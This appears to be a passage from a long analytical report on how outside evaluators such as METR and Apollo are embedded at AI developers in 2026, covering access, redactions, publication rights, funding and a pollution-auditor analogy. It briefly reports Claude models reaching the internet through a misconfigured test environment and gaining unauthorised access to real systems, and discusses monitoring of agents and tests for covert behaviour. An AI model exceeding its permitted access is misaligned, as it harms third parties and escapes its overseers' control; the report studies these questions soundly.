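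The separation between staff worked in the March incident, because the researcher whose server the attacker entered held nothing sensitive, but it failed in May because sensitive data had ended up in the wrong database. A developer can't tell from a written policy whether data has been misplaced in this way. Prompt disclosure is some reassurance, though METR published its account more than three months after the May incident.

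METR had embedded roles at Anthropic and OpenAI that autumn despite the incidents. But the incidents strengthen the case for keeping sensitive material on the developer's own devices, which would also give the developer more control over the work. Evaluators' systems can also cause harm without a leak. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment let Claude models reach the internet, where they gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

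### Taking knowledge to a rival

Encryption and access logs protect files, but not what an embedded evaluator remembers. Anthropic and OpenAI worry that evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to competitors, according to unnamed sources cited by Reuters in October 2026. Reuters reported no case of this happening. One source said discussions covered two precautions: having company employees observe embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

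An observer can stop someone from copying a file, but not from remembering a training method. Observers would also learn how the evaluator tests, which brings back the mutual privacy problem. Employees may be less frank in an interview when a colleague is listening. If the observers come from the developer's technical staff, each round also takes more engineering time.

Barring evaluators from working at more than one company would reduce the risk of an immediate leak. But an evaluator tied to one company cannot compare it with others. METR's exercise in February and March 2026 put the same questions to four companies. If each company had used a different evaluator, differences in the findings might have come from the evaluators' methods instead of the companies' safety. An evaluator with a single client would also have more to lose if that client withdrew.

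The drawbacks of the bar depend on whether it applies to individuals or whole organisations. METR now has arrangements to work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so an organisation-wide bar evidently does not apply to it. A bar on individuals would fit METR's practice of separating projects, and METR could still compare the reports that each team was free to share. But its researchers could not compare the raw evidence, and might miss a weakness that two companies have in common. Few people are qualified to do this work, so assigning them to one company at a time would also limit the number of evaluations.

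Neither precaution would fully remove the fear. An evaluator can finish at one company and take the same knowledge to the next. A waiting period between assignments would help, but it would leave skilled people idle. It is also hard to show evaluators only what is unimportant to a rival. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge risk. A new training method, for example, may be both a trade secret and the cause of a dangerous behaviour. Companies and evaluators then argue over what to redact.

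### When the developer has seen the questions

FrontierMath shows what can happen when the evaluator's secrets are at risk instead of the developer's. It is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI announced in November 2024. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 core problems. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI could test any model and publish the scores, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

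Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. It then disclosed the partnership, but not the ownership or access terms. Many of the mathematicians who had written the problems did not know about the arrangement.

The terms became public after the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* appeared in January 2025. Epoch AI replied that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu said the organization should have pushed harder for openness from the start, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

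Epoch AI did not accuse OpenAI of breaking their verbal agreement, but outsiders had no way to check whether OpenAI kept it. A developer can also benefit from test questions without training on them, for example by trying several versions of a model and keeping the one that scores best. OpenAI also ran its own FrontierMath tests of o3, without Epoch AI. Epoch AI's later results differed from OpenAI's, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists several possible innocent reasons, including more computing power and a different selection of problems.

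Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* still carried a notice that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had exclusive access to part of it. When xAI paid for a test of its Grok 4 model, Epoch AI did not sign a non-disclosure agreement and said it would publish the result whatever it was. To protect the questions, Epoch AI ran a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on another firm's servers, which was possible because the model's weights were public.

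The larger change came in July 2026 with FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark of problems that no mathematician has solved. Epoch AI alone owns it. Any company can buy access to the computer programs that check proposed answers, though OpenAI was the only buyer at launch, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. A developer that studies the questions in advance gains little unfair advantage, because a correct answer is a new result in mathematics however the developer got it. Most safety tests cannot work this way, because a developer can train a model to recognise them.

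## What terms have developers and evaluators agreed so far?

In 2025, outside testing at OpenAI focused on models the company was about to release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had given testers of its o3 model early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. Where it considered this possible and relevant, OpenAI reported their findings in its own system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. METR also published reports under its own name, but it says some of its earlier agreements required it to submit reports to the company for approval.

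METR got a different kind of access that year when it reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic. The company gave METR existing internal documents, answered written questions and let it interview key employees. METR tried to mark where this non-public evidence had informed its conclusions.

The 2026 arrangements gave evaluators more information and usually more freedom to publish, but the terms vary a good deal, even between agreements with the same company.

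| | METR with four companies, February to March | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | METR's study of Anthropic, August to October | METR team inside Anthropic, from October | Apollo at OpenAI, agreed in November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | METR's common process for all four | OpenAI's system for monitoring agents | Speed of AI research; Anthropic could decline requests | Models, safety practices and risk management | Four agreed claims, on specified models and periods |
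| Evaluator's people | Unclear | One researcher from each organisation | Unclear | Six METR staff | Six Apollo staff |
| Place | Unclear | OpenAI's premises and devices, with an escort | Unclear | Anthropic's offices and hardware | Inside OpenAI |
| Contact with the company's staff | Unclear | Some technical staff | Interviews with researchers | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Only staff whom OpenAI authorises |
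| What the company may redact | Any non-public information about itself | Sensitive information | Any non-public information | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
| May the evaluator disclose redactions? | Yes, but METR noted only those it thought highly relevant | Not independently | Yes, and whether findings depended on them | Yes, and it may dispute them | Yes, and how they affect its conclusions |
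| May the company leave unannounced? | Yes, until it approves information for the report | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

### One report on four companies

In the February and March 2026 exercise, METR wrote private reports for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company then approved the non-public facts about itself that METR could use in the public report. A week before the planned publication date, METR sent the companies a draft. METR describes this as a notice, not a request for approval, though it made minor corrections and added some information in response to their comments.

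The companies could therefore stop METR from publishing some facts, but not its conclusions. For example, a company could have stopped METR from stating what share of the company's agents ran without monitoring. METR could still have written that monitoring across the industry was weak, but with less evidence to support the claim.

METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledges that this judgement was subjective, and that some interesting details supporting its main claims were removed without a note.

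A company could leave silently until it approved any of its non-public information for the report. The private reports came before that step, so a company could read METR's findings about it before deciding whether to leave. METR also tried to avoid inviting obvious comparisons between the companies. This probably made it easier for a company with weak safeguards to stay, but it also made the report less useful to readers who wanted to identify such companies.

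### Which companies came back?

The second exercise METR lists, for August to October, did not have the same participants as the first. The dates match METR's study of AI research at Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the resulting report covers only Anthropic.

This doesn't show that the other three refused, because it is unclear whether METR invited anyone else. The subject also changed between the two exercises, from whether agents could run without human knowledge or permission to how much AI was speeding up the development of new models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had started the process with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown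 Calls* (2026).

OpenAI also kept working with METR, through the pilot of its monitoring system, the Hugging Face investigation and the November agreement. There is much less evidence that Google and Meta did, as none of the twelve model evaluations that METR lists as partnerships covers a Google or Meta model. So two of the four companies have clearly continued with METR, but METR has not yet published a second set of answers from the same companies to the same questions.

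METR's work instead covers different subjects at different companies. METR has published separate proposals for assessing alignment (whether models pursue the aims their developers intend), control (whether safeguards would stop them if they did not) and the acceleration of AI research. Anthropic took part in a study of acceleration, while OpenAI agreed in November to work on alignment and monitoring. Each company may have chosen a subject it also wanted to understand. But METR cannot track differences between companies over time if it examines a different subject at each.

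METR's access at Anthropic was deeper in some respects than in the first exercise. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR received test scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and time with researchers who could explain them. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR still received more than it had expected. METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models themselves, whereas in the first exercise it had worked with each company's most capable internal models.

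The redactions were also much heavier. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the right to tell readers this. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed. The redactions also prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration of AI R&D, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

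METR nevertheless disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic had said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below twofold and called a figure above twofold plausible. Using the private figures, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators, as Brinsa explains. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

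In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A company that could rewrite the evaluator's conclusions would probably have changed or removed these passages.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. METR recorded the company's reasons without endorsing them, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

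### A long private report and a short public one

The pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August had tighter terms. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who worked with an escort and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises, according to the Singapore broadcaster CNA. The researchers could examine internal code and documentation and speak with some technical staff. They assessed the monitoring system as it stood on and before 21 July. OpenAI was already expanding that system during the pilot, so the public summary published on 22 October described a version that had since changed.

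METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary of their 61-page report. They also gave OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information from it, and could not independently disclose those redactions. They said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

Keeping the details of a monitoring flaw private is reasonable, since an attacker or a misbehaving agent might use them. Hiding the fact that OpenAI removed something is harder to justify. If the summary does not mention a weakness, readers cannot tell whether the evaluators looked for it and found nothing, or found it and had to leave it out.

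METR and Redwood had better disclosure terms with OpenAI for their August report on the Hugging Face break-in than for their other project with the company that summer. OpenAI redacted non-public information from this report too. The evaluators also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but they could tell readers that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing, Reuters reported.

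The changes of emphasis and tone are harder to assess than the redactions because nothing marks a softened sentence, while a black bar or a note shows where a company removed a fact. METR and Redwood stood by their findings, and some of the changes may have made the report clearer, but a reader would need both drafts to tell which ones did.

### The argument over publication rights

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". Reuters, citing two sources, reported that both companies were still seeking strict control on 5 October. One person familiar with the matter said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by 8 October.

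Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, criteria and conclusions, and decided what to publish. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while they learned how its models operate and built a working relationship with the company.

OpenAI said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. The summer pilot had not followed that practice, since METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. OpenAI also said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

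Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies commonly use such clauses, which leave the evaluator to draw its own conclusions. But if the contract defines almost everything the evaluator sees as confidential, the company can keep out so much evidence that it nearly has a right to approve what is published. How the contract defines "confidential" may therefore matter more than whether it uses the word "approve".

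Evaluators and other researchers had also stated their conditions. In September, more than 200 researchers signed a public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access. These conditions don't bind developers, but publishing them makes it easier to see which ones a particular agreement leaves out.

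### Anthropic's terms improve with each step

When Anthropic announced in September that it had chosen Faculty, the two had not yet agreed on what Faculty could see or how it would report. The planned work included model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended. In mid-October Reuters reported that all of Anthropic's partnerships except the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Anthropic may be able to approve Faculty's first reports if it treats Faculty as a new evaluator.

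Anthropic has given METR the most generous terms that any developer has announced so far. METR's six researchers have Anthropic hardware, office space, and tools roughly equivalent to those of the company's own risk assessment teams. According to UA.News, Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. The company cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents, or its own practices.

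Published descriptions of the remaining limits differ slightly. Reuters reported that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits to METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists much the same categories, but as examples of what Anthropic can redact. Both may be true, but a closed list would protect METR far better, because Anthropic could add to a list of examples.

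Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety-relevant information is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". This category covers much more than customer data, legal advice and model architecture. It may include the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's November report, since McCandlish said the company did not want to reveal what was driving the speedup.

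He also said that the November study began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it. The heavy redactions therefore do not show that Anthropic broke its October terms. METR's first report under those terms will be a better test. If Anthropic again removes most of the strongest evidence, the categories are not narrow in practice.

Evaluators in Anthropic's lower tiers can gain more freedom over time. SecureBio published a pilot review of an earlier risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights afterwards. Both sides have a reason to continue, since SecureBio could gain more freedom and Anthropic learns how far it can trust SecureBio before giving up more control.

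A weakness of the arrangement is that SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish the review that Anthropic will use to decide whether to promote SecureBio. Anthropic could make promotion depend less on its own opinion by stating in advance what an evaluator must do to earn it, such as protecting confidential material across two reviews.

Anthropic compares METR's position with that of bank examiners, whom regulators place permanently inside the largest banks. Like those examiners, METR has office space and daily contact with staff, but the balance of power differs because a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

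### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November give each assessor a different task and different terms. Apollo's team of six will spend four months on four claims, which Mowshowitz quotes from OpenAI's announcement. Apollo is to examine whether:

1. training gave models no incentive to work covertly against their developer;
2. demanding tests fail to bring out such behaviour;
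3. models have not attempted it while the company used them internally;
4. the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Apollo will publish one report on the first claim and another on the rest, and each will list the questions Apollo could not assess. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or threatens intellectual property. UA.News reported that OpenAI agreed not to conceal data merely because it might be unfavourable. OpenAI also may not redact information merely for that reason.

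That promise is hard to enforce when a trade secret is also evidence of risk, because OpenAI could have a legitimate reason to redact it and also benefit from hiding the problem. Apollo's right to explain how a redaction affects its conclusions is probably more useful, because Apollo can use that right without proving why OpenAI removed something.

The rules on employees are more unusual. If someone approaches Apollo without OpenAI's authorisation, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. Apollo also can't publish information from any employee discussion unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

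Suppose an authorised engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week in August. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it found. If the records were unavailable, it could ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's statement. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal but not the statement.

This protects OpenAI against a report based on a mistaken remark. The ability to report a refusal also discourages OpenAI from refusing without a good reason. But a request for confirmation may reveal who spoke to Apollo, especially if few people knew the fact. Employees who understand this may say only what the company has already said.

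METR's agreement gives it more freedom to set its own priorities and repeat or change its experiments, within the agreed access and resources for OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI has also tentatively agreed to a second assessment of its monitoring. The first assessment found several flaws in OpenAI's systems, so the tentative agreement is some of the best evidence that a developer will invite an evaluator back after an embarrassing result. The evidence would be stronger if METR can disclose redactions the second time.

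Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Mother Jones points out that Goodfire's terms are the vaguest of the four. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may still make models safer, but readers would need to know more about Goodfire's right to publish criticism before treating it as an outside check on OpenAI's claims.

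### Does this amount to "employee-like access"?

Many AI safety researchers said the November terms fell well short of Altman's promise. Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She found it strange to say someone had an employee's access if they could discuss company information only with approved colleagues and could not read Slack. METR had written in October that assessors should ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

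Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also told Boise State Public Radio that assessors could ask to speak with employees not yet on the approved list and had a way to get official statements about things they had learned informally.

OpenAI cites the lack of industry standards in its defence. That explains why the four agreements differ, but it is a weaker defence against the charge that OpenAI broke a promise, because an ordinary employee's access is a fairly clear benchmark even without an industry standard. Anthropic had also given METR close to that level of access a month earlier. But it has done so for only one evaluator, with which it had already worked on several reviews, and its newer partners get less. OpenAI may also expand access as it works longer with its evaluators.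 Adding staff contacts or internal messages in the next phase would be better evidence of this than its stated intention to deepen the relationships.

The dispute became more bitter because OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees. They later said they worried that the company was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside evaluators in the Hugging Face investigation. After the November announcement, he wrote that embedded auditing would achieve its aims only if auditors really got employee-level access. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

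Boise State Public Radio's report quotes OpenAI's defence of the assessor programme but gives no explanation from the company for the dismissals, and it does not say that the three employees lost their jobs because of their views on evaluators. Korbak had inside knowledge of the earlier arrangement, so his opinion of the new terms is worth hearing, but he is also criticising the company that dismissed him.

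The dismissals could affect future evaluations, whatever the reason for them. An evaluator who returns to a company benefits from a contact who knows which records exist and whom to ask. If that person has gone, the evaluator has to repeat some of the work from the first round. Other employees may also speak less freely if they suspect, even wrongly, that helping evaluators is bad for their careers.

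### How much control can the host keep?

A form of host control can be judged by whether the developer could use it to change or hide a finding without readers noticing. Control over where researchers work mostly doesn't allow this. A researcher who must use an OpenAI laptop in an OpenAI office can still conclude that the company's monitoring is poor. The developer may be able to see which files the researcher opens and prepare a defence, but it cannot alter the conclusion.

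Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of a research team. This is acceptable if the approval is limited to security checks. If OpenAI can reject someone for any reason, it can keep out the person most likely to find a certain kind of fault without the public knowing. An evaluator could guard against this by reporting how many candidates the company rejected, without naming them.

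A narrow scope also leaves a finding independent, as long as the report states the limits. METR can reach a sound conclusion about OpenAI's largest training run even though it will learn little about the others. But readers, or the company's press office, may treat a finding about one run as a judgment of the whole company.

It is much more harmful for the developer to control the evidence within the agreed scope. If the Hugging Face investigators had not noticed the gaps in their transcripts, they would have drawn their conclusion from an incomplete record. An evaluator needs to choose its own samples, or at least see a full index of what exists, to know what is missing.

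Approved staff lists harm some evaluations more than others. An evaluator measuring a model's hacking ability may need an engineer only to explain the software. But one asking whether staff respond to alarms depends heavily on what people say, and managers could choose those who will give a reassuring answer. Apollo's right to suggest names helps, though private interviews with people the evaluator picks would help more.

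A developer's right to approve the whole report removes editorial independence, even if the developer never uses it. When a report is favourable, readers cannot tell whether the developer would have approved it regardless of its findings. Anthropic is open about this difference in its tiers, and its lowest tier is better understood as confidential advice that Anthropic may later release.

Redaction is the hardest case. METR's November report was independent in the ordinary sense, since METR chose its methods and contradicted the company's public account, but outsiders could not check most of the reasoning. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this is a serious problem because the science of how humans might lose control of AI is very young. Companies rarely make standardised claims that an outsider could verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring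 whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Independent experts may therefore disagree about the same evidence.

Her argument is persuasive where a conclusion rests on judgement. An auditor's opinion on company accounts can be short because it refers to detailed rules that accountants share, but readers of METR's estimate have no such rules to rely on. McCandlish's reply is also persuasive, since full publication might help other developers move faster. One way to satisfy both would be to let a second evaluator examine the redacted evidence and publish whether it agrees. This would check METR's judgement without giving rivals the details, though more people would see the secrets.

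If a developer redacts material, the evaluator should at least be able to say so and explain whether the omission affects its conclusions. Otherwise, readers may mistake a partial account for a complete one. Apollo and METR's team at Anthropic can do this, but METR and Redwood could not do so independently after the summer pilot.

A silent exit can distort the overall picture without making any single finding less independent. Suppose an evaluator examines ten developers and finds serious problems at three, and two of those three leave after reading their private reports. The published findings on the remaining eight are all accurate, but the apparent rate of serious problems is one in eight instead of three in ten.

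The evaluator could prevent silent exits by naming all participants at the start. A company that left would then have to explain itself, which would discourage leaving, but some companies might not join on those terms. METR allowed silent exits in its first exercise, when nobody knew whether four rival companies would take part. Now that all four have taken part once, METR has a stronger case for asking them to join the next exercise publicly.

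## Does depending on access or money soften the findings?

An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to avoid findings that would end the arrangement. An arrangement may therefore last because the developer tolerates criticism or because the evaluator withholds it. Outsiders usually can't tell which, so a long relationship doesn't by itself show that the arrangement works.

A long relationship with a developer can even be evidence that an evaluator hides faults. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one evaluator publishes everything it finds and another always leaves out serious faults. Each has a 25% chance of finding a serious fault in any round, and the developer ends the arrangement half the time when such a fault is published. The candid evaluator has a 51% chance of lasting five rounds, while the other is certain to last. If an outsider initially thinks an evaluator is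 equally likely to be either one, and learns only that it has lasted five rounds, they should then think it 66% likely to be the one that hides faults. After ten rounds, the figure is 79%.

If an evaluator publishes one serious fault and the developer invites it back, an outsider can conclude that the evaluator doesn't hide everything it finds. Real evaluators are harder to classify, because they can soften a report without hiding a serious fault or writing anything false.

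### What METR held back

METR was unusually open about this problem in its report on the February and March 2026 exercise. It linked the silent exits and its restraint over redactions to its need for strong relationships with companies. It also disclosed that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its core assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, although it made these choices and avoided comparing companies. It says future assessments need clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and the public.

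The only claims METR mentions leaving out are unflattering, so readers can't tell whether it was as strict with flattering ones. Leaving out weak claims is normally good practice, but if an evaluator leaves out only the unflattering ones, its report can be too favorable overall, even if every sentence is accurate.

METR criticized Anthropic's risk report in May and disagreed with the company in November, which suggests that any softening has limits. But without a second assessment of the same evidence, outsiders can't tell how large the effect was.

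### Dependence on access

METR takes no payment from developers, but it needs access to their models. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR said that working with unreleased models and using products without paying for all the computing power give it an incentive to have "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

Developers can also limit what an honest evaluator finds by giving it little time. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days, reduced the scope of its assessment to fit, and then got only four days. It disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluation conditions. The standard says at least 20 business days are often necessary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

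Evaluators also depend on employees' willingness to talk. OpenAI told CNBC (2026) that it had dismissed the three safety employees for violating its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

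Evaluators have some bargaining power, because a developer that has publicly promised outside assessment needs a credible assessor and there are few to choose from. But an evaluator that stopped working with the developer would lose access it could not get elsewhere.

### A trial with pollution auditors

The best causal evidence on auditors' dependence comes from a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential had been required to hire and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. They paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, well below the estimated cost of measuring emissions properly, and some auditors were apparently inventing the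 readings.

The experiment covered 473 plants and gave about half of them a new system:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.
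4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution, but backchecks found that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system made such false reports about 80% less likely.

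Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new system. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors. In Gujarat, at least, better incentives overcame much of the bias that earlier researchers had suggested was unavoidable once auditors are deeply involved in a client's interests.

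The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut water pollution. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that drop, and limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for the worst offenders, so other plants had less reason to respond to honest audits.

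The researchers introduced the changes together, so they could not separate the effects of assignment, central payment and backchecks. They have some weaker evidence that the accuracy bonus helped, since reported pollution levels rose sharply when it began. They also think higher pay alone would have achieved little, because without monitoring an auditor could simply have kept the extra money.

### What carries over to AI

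Central payment would be the easiest part of the Gujarat scheme to copy, but it would change little for METR, which is already funded by donations. In Gujarat, central payment worked together with a rule that plants could not dismiss their auditors. An AI developer can dismiss an evaluator it doesn't pay by ending the evaluator's access. Taking away that power would probably do more for METR's independence than changing where its money comes from.

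Random assignment is harder to copy, partly because AI evaluators are far fewer and more specialised than Gujarat's auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, all certified to do much the same work. A random draw among AI evaluators might send a biology group to examine the monitoring of coding agents. Evaluators also need time to learn how a company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that an auditor should stay with a company for longer than a year where this learning is costly.

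Some parts of an AI evaluation are easier to backcheck than pollution readings, because a saved model stays the same while emissions can change between visits. A second evaluator could run the same tests on the same version, with enough runs to allow for the randomness in a model's answers. Judgements are much harder to backcheck, because no instrument can measure whether METR was right to call a risk low. A bonus for accuracy would be hard to design for the same reason.

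The biggest difference is that Gujarat's plants had a legal duty to submit an audit, and the regulator could close a plant that didn't. About 70% of plants in the new system submitted audits each year, and the rate in the old system was not significantly different, so losing the choice of auditor does not seem to have deterred plants from submitting. A developer that shares voluntarily can refuse much more easily. The trial is strong evidence that an auditor's incentives affect its findings, but it provides little evidence about whether AI developers would accept similar changes to their evaluations.

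### How evaluators are paid now

METR gets most of its income from donations and also has a small technical contract from the European AI Office. METR says its donors include foundations, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, and UK AISI. CNBC reports that in August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in total contributions in 2024.

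METR's policy on donations has become stricter. In an undated post in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder said it was open to donations from AI company employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as these made up less than half its funding. METR now refuses donations from anyone who works at a frontier developer. It still accepts free tokens, which can be worth a lot, as the theft of its key in March showed.

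Faculty has a more direct financial tie to the company it evaluates. Anthropic pays for Faculty's work, citing the importance and urgency of the task. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies, NPR reports, and neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict.

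Investors fund some evaluators. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry-specific tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in August and grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year. With investors' money, an evaluator doesn't have to rely on one developer's fees at first, but investors eventually expect a return, and large developers are among the most obvious customers.

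The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), sets a stricter standard than some of these arrangements meet. Its conditions are that no frontier developer owns or governs the evaluator, does other significant business with it, or makes its payment depend on the findings. Accenture's other work with Anthropic appears to break the second condition, unless that work is too small to be significant. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's own stated criteria also rule out financial dependence on the company. Accenture as a whole is large enough to do without Anthropic's evaluation fees, but the staff who do the work may depend on the contract much more.

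A ban on payment that depends on findings doesn't stop a developer from paying this year's evaluator a fixed fee and hiring someone else next year if it dislikes the report. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the evaluator's worry to CNBC as "Is my business going to dry up?"

Donations also create dependence. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many evaluators belong to one network that grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, and that the same people sit on several boards. One METR board member, for example, was also a founding adviser at Transluce. The head of Guidelight, another organisation he discusses, used to work for OpenAI and for Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because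 of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

None of this shows that METR changed a finding to please a donor. Donors who worry about extreme risks might also push an evaluator towards more alarming findings, while dependence on developers for access pushes it towards more lenient ones. The two pressures may affect different findings, so they won't necessarily cancel out.

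### Who should pay, and who should choose?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the fullest recent set of proposals, calls for evaluators to disclose their financial relationships, for standard terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who know the problem well but whose organisations would benefit from a larger auditing industry.

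The main proposals, there and elsewhere, do not all address the same kind of dependence:

| Proposal | Does it reduce dependence? | Would developers share less willingly? |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled or government funding | On fees, but not on access | Probably not much |
| A third party assigns the evaluator | Yes, if the developer can't easily reject or dismiss it | Yes, probably more than under any other proposal |
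| Rotation between evaluators | Partly | Yes, because each newcomer costs time and learns secrets |
| Waiting periods before staff change sides | On hopes of a job with the developer | Probably not much |
| Backchecks by a second evaluator | No, but they make softening riskier | Somewhat, because more people see the evidence |

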